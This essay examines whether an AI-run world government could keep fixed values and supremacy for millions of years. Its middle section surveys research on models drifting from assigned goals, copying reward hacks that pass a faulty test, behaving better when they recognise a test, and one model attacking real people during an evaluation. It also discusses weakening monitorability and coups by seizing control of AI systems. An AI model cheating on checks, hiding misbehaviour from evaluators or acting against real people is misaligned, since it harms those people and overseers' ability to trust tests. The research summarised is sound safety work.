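Testers might also change when they studied the information that had changed another system. If at least a few remained unaffected and reported the change, the institution could reset the others. But no one would report a change that every tester considered an improvement.

### A billion self-modifications

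An AI system that redesigned itself would risk damaging its goals each time, but it would also have a strong reason to be careful. Tomasik quotes a 2008 essay by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered the agent to enjoy burning books, it would destroy what it now wants to preserve. That outcome is terrible by the agent's present goal, so the agent would go to great lengths to prevent the alteration. An agent that reasons clearly would have the same motive to preserve many other goals, though not necessarily the ability.

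Tomasik compares a stable set of goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball may roll around for a long time, but once it falls in, it stays there until something knocks it out. Even a very small risk could knock it out if the system took that risk often enough. Suppose that a system modifies itself a billion times, and that each modification has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that all of them succeed is

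(1 − 10^-9)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

A system this reliable therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once. A 99% chance of no failures would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per modification.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher whom Tomasik also quotes, argues similarly that a self-improving AI must prove its changes correct. He says that an AI making a billion modifications without proofs is practically certain to go wrong, but that proofs give it some chance of success if its designers get everything else right.

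Tomasik thinks such proofs would be extremely difficult. He expects AGI to come from learning methods that often produce systems nobody can interpret, and suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove anything about it. A system may also be unable to verify a successor more intelligent than itself. Even a valid proof would cover only what somebody had stated formally. It might show that the successor will maximise the same formula, but the formula could lose its meaning in an ontological crisis.

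A singleton could reduce the problem by modifying its systems less often. Tomasik notes that competing AGIs might have to improve themselves quickly at the expense of their goals, but a power without rivals would not face that pressure. For an even chance of lasting a million years without failure, the failure risks of all the modifications made in that time must add up to about 0.7.

| Time between modifications | Number in a million years | Highest risk per modification for an even chance |
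|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 million | 1.9 in a billion |
| 1 year | 1 million | 7 in 10 million |
| 1 century | 10,000 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 7 in 1,000 |

An institution that changed its systems once a century could tolerate a risk per change more than 36,000 times higher than one that changed them daily. If it also used tests to catch and reverse all but one in a thousand failures, a one-in-a-million risk of failure would become a one-in-a-billion risk of lasting damage. However, the failures most likely to escape would be those that nobody had designed a test to find.

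### Goals without a fixed location

All these safeguards depend on the institution having a definite goal to protect. Tomasik thinks AGI might instead form a society of many interacting parts, like an ecosystem or an economy, in which no single part contains the goals of the whole. If a world government's values emerged from such interactions, they would change as the society changed.

Values could shift in this way even if no individual's values changed. Tomasik discusses a 2014 argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machines may adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children adopt their parents' or employees their employers'. An owner with 1% of the world's resources might then keep 1% of the influence over the future. Christiano accepts that this holds only on average and that actual shares could vary considerably.

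Suppose that two blocs in a society have different values and start with equal wealth, and that in each century one of them, chosen at random, gains 10% relative to the other. Each bloc's expected share of the wealth remains one half, but after a million years there is an even chance that one is more than 600 times as rich as the other. The society's overall values would then be very different, even though nobody had changed their mind.

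A world government might respond by choosing one explicit goal and installing it in every agent. Tomasik observes that totalitarian societies tried something similar, with moderate but short-lived success. If those agents were digital minds, the government could edit rebellious impulses out of their code. In the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, only the AI systems doing its essential work would need to share its goal, rather than every agent.

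Hanson doubts that designers could isolate the values of even those systems. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* (2017), he argues that more capable systems tend to be larger and more complex, and that many parts of such a system influence what it does, so changing any of them could change its values in practice. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, he argues that immortality does not guarantee stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it still changes and rots.

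Christiano replies, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that AI avoids the usual problems of delegation because its owner designs it to specification. A firm has to rely on employees with their own interests, and it cannot restore its founder from a backup. This is a good reply to the comparison with firms, but the comparison with software is harder to dismiss. Owners can already copy programs perfectly, yet they keep changing them, mainly because users, hardware and laws change. Hanson's examples therefore suggest that the greatest danger comes from having to adapt.

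In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson allows that designers might build competitive AI systems whose values are small, modular, redundantly stored and insulated from other changes. But he expects competition and shifts in influence to make even those values drift. A singleton would be unusually well placed to limit both competition and shifts in influence.

### Arguments that persuade every copy

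Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's systems accept it because they share the same flaw in reasoning. The civilisation adopts the new arrangement, which produces something other than pleasure, and so it stops achieving its goal even though every system still has that goal.

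A critic of *AGI and Lock-in* raised this example in an online discussion. It is a severe case of the flaw shared by the eleven copies, because more reviewers would only add support for the mistake. Locking in one arrangement of matter would not solve the problem either, because that arrangement might be faulty, and another bad argument could convince the civilisation to pursue it in a self-defeating way.

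AI systems may be particularly likely to make such mistakes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, points out that training AI takes large amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. AI might therefore become better at producing plausible arguments than at making philosophical progress. Dai also describes arguments and counterarguments as an exponentially growing tree. If every point has three serious replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. No one can examine them all, and philosophers who have read the same literature often still disagree.

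Giving a human the final decision might not help much. Tomasik doubts that one person, or even a large group, could sensibly judge the plans of extremely fast systems that knew far more than any human. Whoever reviewed the plans would probably depend on those same systems to explain them.

One defence is to repeat important reasoning under many conditions and have many kinds of reviewers examine it. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest a more cautious policy, in which weak AI systems learn to recognise arguments that cause trouble and keep those arguments away from the other systems. When a decision is unavoidable, the institution chooses a safe option even if a better one may exist. In the pleasure example, it would keep the old arrangement and give up the promised doubling.

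This policy works only if the institution can identify a safe option. It also needs a filter that can recognise dangerous arguments without being persuaded by them. A filter that blocks every surprising conclusion will block true ones too. The institution could go further by limiting most systems to narrow jobs, allowing a few to work on technology, and barring all of them from studying ethics. However, technical decisions often raise philosophical questions. For example, engineers who build a machine for copying minds must decide whether the copy is the same person before they can say whether it is safe to destroy the original.

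Some persuasive arguments may be correct. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers eventually discover, institutions with very different founding values might come to agree. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, in this case, many value systems would be stable only in institutions that refused to investigate certain philosophical questions.

### What stagnation would cost

Some of the confidence that Finnveden and colleagues have in very long stability rests on the possibility of stopping change altogether.

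| Claim | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution could preserve detailed information about its values | "Solid" |
| It could build AGI systems aligned with those values | Less certain, but probably achievable with enough time and effort |
| It could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent | More likely than not |
| A civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years | Especially confident, because it could stagnate completely |
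| A society could remain stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, leaving aside alien civilisations, and at least 20% likely |

These judgements concern what would be feasible for a determined institution with AGI, and do not predict that anyone will build one. The authors know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

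Complete stagnation would prevent much of that drift. A society that invented nothing new would seldom face a case its founders had not considered, so its AI systems would have little to learn. It could keep resetting its AI judges to the same tested state and would not need to redesign them.

A society that stopped growing could give up a great deal of wealth, since an economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about seven times larger in a century. It would also have to do without any medicines it had not already invented. A singleton that waited until technological maturity to stop growing would lose much less, because few important inventions would remain.

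A civilisation that stopped developing before it could leave Earth would also limit how long it could last, because complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. Its order could still last a million years, but not a trillion. Like other rigid orders, a frozen society would also be vulnerable to natural changes it could not stop.

The moral harm could be greater. An order that froze the world's laws in 1750 would have preserved slavery. Today's values may contain errors that are just as hard to see. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether human preferences are the right target for AI, since some people are sadists. According to *Liberalism Forever* (2026), much recent writing on the long-term future suggests that the path to the best outcomes is narrow and that small errors could lead to permanent catastrophe.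 If that is right, a society that stopped moral inquiry early would probably make some of its mistakes permanent.

Founders who waited to freeze their values might lose the ones they hoped to protect, though freezing them early would also preserve the founders' ignorance. Tomasik thinks that even if some future civilisation succeeds in preserving its goals, values may by then have drifted so far that people today would find them almost completely alien.

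Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways to make this choice less stark. An institution could start out stable enough to last a few decades, then make itself more stable as its members became more confident about what they wanted. It could also let its values change only in approved ways, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. This would avoid much of the harm of stagnation, but a bad argument could still persuade its voters and thinkers.

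## What tests of present AI systems show about stable values

The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would need AI systems that keep a goal while they work, copies whose errors are mostly independent, and tests that can detect disloyalty. Researchers have studied all three with today's language models. Recent models usually keep an assigned goal when they work alone, but many lose it when they take over from an agent that has already strayed from it, and cheating can spread quickly among copies of one model. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good values than it used to be.

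### Keeping an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over the next 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal, such as maximising profit, though none told it to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

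When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding sentences that told the agent this was its only goal removed nearly all the drift.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit for a while so that they could cut emissions later, and then to return to their original goal. A government that takes emergency powers to win a war faces a similar problem when the war ends. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing the temporary goal for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 of its runs, though under the hardest conditions it failed to sell some of the old ones. Most models drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

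To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues then filled the temporary phase with a single repeated word. This produced little drift, so the length of the record was probably not the cause. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, it drifted much more, which suggests that agents imitate whatever pattern of behaviour they find in their record. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

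### Drift inherited from a predecessor

Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Under the same kind of pressure, these models showed almost no drift in 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters while drifting from its goal. Each model had the same instructions as GPT-4o mini and could read the whole record.

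Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably kept to it. After GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited.

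These results matter for the plan to restore AI judges from a saved state, because a restored judge might repeat its predecessors' mistakes if it is given a long record of their decisions.

Inherited drift was much rarer in a simulated emergency room, possibly because the task was simpler. The agents were instructed to see insured patients first, then pressured to see the sickest first. An agent that drifted would arguably have had better values, so a low drift score shows obedience to instructions, regardless of whether the instructions are good. A short test of obedience also predicted drift poorly. Qwen3 ranked third at following its standing instructions when a user contradicted them, but it inherited drift in several settings.

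Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 quarters to require the reverse goal, both models consistently kept pursuing the old one. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will become harder to steer as they grow more competent and more aware of their situation. If that is correct, the founders of an AI-run order would find it easier to preserve their values but harder to correct a mistake in them.

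### Cheating that spreads between copies

Agents that behave well alone may still lead one another to misbehave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer that test required, which the instructions forbade.

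Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
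| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and in nearly every case rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |

These rates come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, since agents often gave its acceptance as their reason for copying it. Seeing a cheat also shows agents a method that works, which may explain why many copied even a rejected one.

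Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

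Majority votes depend on copies making errors independently, but in these experiments one approved error could lead nearly every copy to repeat it. Having an institution's judges vote before they saw one another's opinions would not help if the error came from something they had all read. Among agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated under the ordinary instructions, and 30 of 68 cheated when also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Eleven independent voters would produce a cheating majority about once in 70,000 cases at the lower rate and about once in three at the higher rate.

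Resetting the agents did reduce cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The successor agents in Menon and colleagues' study had inherited a full record, so a short handover may be much safer than a complete one, though it would also leave out more of what a successor needs to know.

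Models also differed greatly. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. By the usual statistical standard, that result is consistent with a cheating rate of up to 3.5%. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

### Responsibility in teams

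A team can depart from its members' values even when none of them breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers.

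The teams' software missed more cases than the single agents' software. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. For the two least capable models, the gap was 1 and 5 points. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

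Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the news results much less clearly. The programmers were mostly following their instructions to finish their own parts. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related fault, in which an agent puts its own role above the team's goal. For example, a checker may keep rejecting answers that are good enough.

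Peer review and group chats did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the software. The share of sepsis cases caught was on average 32 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team, compared with a 24-point advantage for a single agent. A similar arrangement, with the agent responsible for ethics outside the normal chain of command, worked when teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical clients.

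A world government would have to divide its work among many systems, so it could fail to achieve its founders' purposes even if every system were loyal. The remedy resembles the central body that Finnveden and colleagues would allow to interpret a complex goal, and it has the same weakness, because an agent with authority over everything could do the most damage if its values changed. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models and treated the single agent's choices as the standard, which assumes those choices were good.

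### Beliefs that become uniform and fixed

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a tendency in the opposite direction. AI systems learn opinions from what people write and repeat them to users, who then write more of the same. A user who takes the AI's answer as independent evidence is partly counting their own earlier opinion twice.

In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, one AI system advises *N* − 1 users, and everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number from imperfect observations. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the influence of old evidence by

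(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this figure is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence counts for so much that new observations cannot correct it, and the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 users, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. Having a billion users would not necessarily make this outcome more likely, since people may give less weight to each member of a larger group.

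Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, starting from real opinions posted on Reddit. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" without knowing that it got its views from them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. Unlike real people, these agents could not check facts or argue with one another.

The evidence from real users is mixed. In about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among those using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. Variety generally turned downward when a new version of a model was released, as we would expect if the feedback loop were real. When Qiu and colleagues followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They regard the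 evidence as preliminary, and other changes at the same dates could explain it.

If all the citizens of a singleton consulted the same AI, their beliefs might become very uniform, which would help an order that depended on shared belief. Those beliefs would not necessarily be the founders', because the feedback loop entrenches whatever the early errors favour. Vaid's agents also copied one another, but their copying produced rapid change. Copying could therefore make an order rigid while everyone agreed, but unstable as soon as its institutions approved a bad example.

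### Whether tests can verify values

Finnveden and colleagues expect capable testers to design simulated crises that an AI system cannot tell from real ones. Today's testers are finding this harder as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests, a new model often suspected that it was being evaluated.

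Anthropic found the same trend when it audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Awareness of a test seemed to influence a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

One informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another new Claude model a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. But if the pattern is general, a test that the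 model recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an evaluation of its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were part of a simulation. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. This is a problem for any institution that tests its AI with realistic simulations, because a system used to simulated emergencies might not take a real one seriously.

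Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their dispositions might change suddenly as they become larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to block publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

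The limited ability of today's models is a good reason to worry less about them, but that reason would not apply under a world government whose AI systems could run everything.

### Developers keep revising the values

Even a reliable test needs a standard to measure against, and developers keep changing their standards. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles in the constitution it uses to train Claude with a document that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five broad values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

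Both companies have moved away from specific rules because they want models to use judgement in situations the rules do not cover. If Hanson is right about abstract values, this change may make it harder for the companies to pass on their values accurately. Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as cheema notes. peralice's result suggests that Claude has not fully adopted even this fairly precise standard.

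The revisions were the companies' choice, so they do not show that AI systems cannot keep stable values. Anthropic puts human oversight first partly because its current models' values may be flawed.

### From hours to a million years

Nobody designed these systems to keep their values for centuries, and developers usually replace them within a year or two. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of what a determined institution could achieve with better technology and much more time to test it. Newer models have already withstood pressure that made GPT-4o mini abandon its goal.

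The successes are no easier to extrapolate. Arike and colleagues' longest runs simulated more than 18 years of trading, but the models processed only about as much text as a novel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, but at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% per run. To show with the same confidence that a system's yearly risk of failure was below 7 in 10 million, testers would need to observe about 4.3 million years of operation without a failure.

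A human government could not be tested for 4.3 million years, but AI systems can run in parallel, so 4.3 million copies could complete that many years of operation in one year. The test would detect only faults that appear within a year, under conditions the testers had thought to include. If the copies shared a flaw that emerged only after a century of accumulated records, all 4.3 million would pass.

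## Whether a dominant power could keep its supremacy

An AI-run institution could keep its founders' values and still lose power to rebels, a rival or a natural disaster. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution could protect itself against almost anything except a powerful alien civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill largely agrees in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), and adds that a government secure for only ten years could use that time to make itself secure for longer. Their argument is fairly convincing for a power confined to Earth, although one flaw in its computers might bring it down everywhere at once. A power that spread to other stars would find it harder to keep control, because its orders could take thousands of years to arrive.

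### Loyal AI in place of soldiers and officials

Finnveden and colleagues point out that governments have fallen or changed course because foreigners intervened, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or their own people rebelled. Foreign intervention and rebellion can work together. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish conquered it with the help of local peoples who had grievances against the Aztecs. Rebels against a world government could not get help from abroad.

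Rebellions often succeed because the people meant to stop them join in or stand aside. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd mutinied rather than keep firing on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would not mutiny. If they also grew the food, generated the power and ran the offices, a general strike would achieve nothing, and dissidents could threaten the institution only by attacking it. Finnveden and colleagues expect such attacks to fail, since the institution could build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber people. They also see no basic obstacle to administering the whole world, given that China already governs nearly a fifth of the world's population.

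An order this secure need not be a tyranny. It could prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting.

The argument assumes that the systems stay loyal, which tests of present AI cannot establish. Loyal systems might also make one kind of coup easier. A general who wants to seize power today has to win over many soldiers, any of whom might refuse or inform on him. Someone who could change an AI army's instructions might need only a few accomplices, or none. The institution could require many separate approvals for any change to those instructions, but correcting a mistake in them would then take longer.

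### What surveillance would cost

Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of a separate loyal AI system watching each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips that together could probably match the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600, and watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly six times the world's present yearly output.

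But cost does not look like a lasting obstacle, because the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The bill would drop to about a sixth of present output after twenty years at the slower rate, or about 2% after ten years at the faster one. Existing chip designs are approaching physical limits, which may slow the fall, but AGI would probably also make the world much richer.

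Most of this watching would probably be unnecessary. To stay dominant, the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from leaving to found a civilisation beyond its reach. It would have little reason to censor ideas, because dislike of the regime alone could not threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues allow exceptions for arguments that might corrupt the institution's own AI systems and for technologies that might be dangerous in other hands. For example, an institution that relied on less capable AI because that AI's goals were more stable would have to stop anyone else from building more capable AI.

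AI more capable than the institution's own would also be the hardest thing to monitor, because a weaker system may not understand what a stronger one is doing. The institution would have to keep its own AI at the forefront or ban anything superior.

A dominant power would need almost perfect security to keep its supremacy for a million years. If one group a year made a serious attempt to overthrow it, each attempt could have at most about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of success for the power to have an even chance of lasting that long. Finnveden and colleagues expect a serious attempt to need many suspicious actions, which would give the power more chances to detect it. If a plot took ten steps and each had an independent one in five chance of escaping notice, only about one plot in 10 million would go undetected. However, the chances would not be independent if plotters found a blind spot they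 could use for every step, and more plots would then go undetected.

### Immortal rulers and designed citizens

MacAskill thinks AGI could let rulers escape death and so avoid the succession problem that changed the communist regimes. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to closely imitate it. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and the regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

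Stalin is an odd choice for this purpose. If each copy wanted power for itself, a Politburo made up of his copies would consist entirely of ambitious, suspicious men who knew how the others thought. An AI built to serve one particular Stalin would be much safer for him than a copy.

Hanson doubts that immortality keeps values stable, and in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he argues that it does not produce a takeover either. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete with one another and none has taken over the world. Hanson thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's 2022 book could lead to permanent rule, in which a single AI improves so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen. MacAskill's later paper relies on a somewhat broader possibility, in which AI accelerates growth so sharply that a country with a small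 lead soon becomes far stronger than all the others. That could explain how a power gained supremacy, but the power would still need some other way to keep its goals from changing.

A regime might also design its citizens. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime that knew its citizens would never rebel would not need to watch them. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to future evidence, and a ruler could fix his political goals in the same way.

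These methods would protect a regime from dissent, but citizens who approve of everything will not tell their rulers that a policy is failing. A ruler who has made a belief unshakeable also cannot drop it when it becomes dangerous.

### New technology and natural disasters

Inventions have often upset political orders. Farming, for instance, let larger groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy over the equality of earlier bands. Such surprises would end at technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably survive those that came before then, because its loyal AI systems could adopt any useful invention. Outsiders could threaten it only with something that its values prevented it from using and that gave them an enormous advantage.

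The period before maturity could still be turbulent. AGI could think much faster than people, and Finnveden and colleagues expect this to speed up wars and shifts of power as well as research. If politics sped up a hundredfold, each calendar year would contain a century's worth of political conflict. An order with the average empire's hazard rate would then have an even chance of ending within about two years. This gives rulers a strong reason to invest in stability early, even if they only want to keep power during their own lifetimes.

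Natural disasters seem less threatening. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of killing everyone or causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. If the risk stayed at that level, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years.

An AI-run order should do much better. Biological diseases could not infect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and computers could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. The institution could also keep the equipment it needed to rebuild at sites around the world, as it would with copies of its data.

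### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need all these protections at the start. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a new world government can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, then use the twenty to prepare for another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, a government could pass the point of no return well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

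The arithmetic is more favourable than it may seem. After *n* periods, the government has lasted

10 × (2^n − 1) years.

Sixteen periods come to about 655,000 years and seventeen to 1.3 million, so the government has to succeed only seventeen times to last a million years. If it has an independent 95% chance of getting through each period, the chance that it gets through all of them is

0.95^17 ≈ 0.42.

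The estimate of long-term survival depends mostly on the assumption that each period lasts twice as long as the one before but carries the same 5% risk. Over the first ten years, that risk is slightly higher than an average past empire faced. The seventeenth period lasts about 655,000 years, so a 5% risk over that time means a yearly hazard of about 8 in 100 million, more than 40,000 times lower than an empire's.

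Past rulers also wanted to turn a secure decade into a secure century, but the historical data show no sign that states became steadily safer with age. For empires and old states, the risk of ending in any given year stayed roughly constant, and for constitutions it fell only a little after its peak. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on AI giving rulers, within the first few periods, something their predecessors lacked.

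To last for ever, a dominant power would need more than repeated success at the same odds. The table shows what happens when the risk of failure changes from one period to the next.

| Risk of failure in each period | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 2% | None |
| 5% every time | 42% | None |
| 5%, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on | 84% | None |
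| 5%, then half the previous risk each time | 90% | 90% |

As with yearly hazards, a government has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its risks add up to a finite total. The risks in the third row do not, so the government in that row eventually fails. Risks that halve each time never total more than 10%.

The rulers would also have to keep wanting power. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give it up, but thinks almost any goal gives a ruler reason to keep it, because power helps people protect whatever they value. He also suggests that the American founders may have unintentionally started a process that entrenches their values. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-run institutions on liberal principles, some of the values in its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

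### Cybersecurity

Keeping copies in many places protects an institution against fires and earthquakes, but one program might attack every copy. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could prevent its own destruction. They think some attacks might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a more divided one.

The institution's cryptography might also turn out to have a mathematical weakness. If an AI army recognised its orders by a digital signature, anyone who learned to forge that signature could command the army.

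Inspection may also miss a deliberately hidden flaw. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. In 2015 the task was to write software for verifying that a country had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A programming language that allows mathematical proofs might have prevented this trick, but people could still misunderstand what the program was supposed to do.

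No enemy state would be looking for flaws in a singleton's software, and if the singleton stopped changing that software, it could spend centuries checking the same code. Its own staff and AI systems would then be the most dangerous attackers, because they would know the code best.

### Governing across light-years

A government on one planet can send orders anywhere on it in less than a second. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so news of a rebellion could take 100,000 years to reach the government, and any response would take at least as long again. An essay in Nautilus compares the problem to calling the police about a robbery and waiting three weeks for them to arrive. It concludes that a cosmic government probably could not respond to conflicts in time.

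In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that a world government might ban distant colonies because independent ones could drop its limits on population or economic competition. A single group that escaped and kept expanding could undo all the government's other successes. The danger grows with the number of colonies. If each of 1,000 colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away in any year, the government would have an even chance of losing at least one within 693 years.

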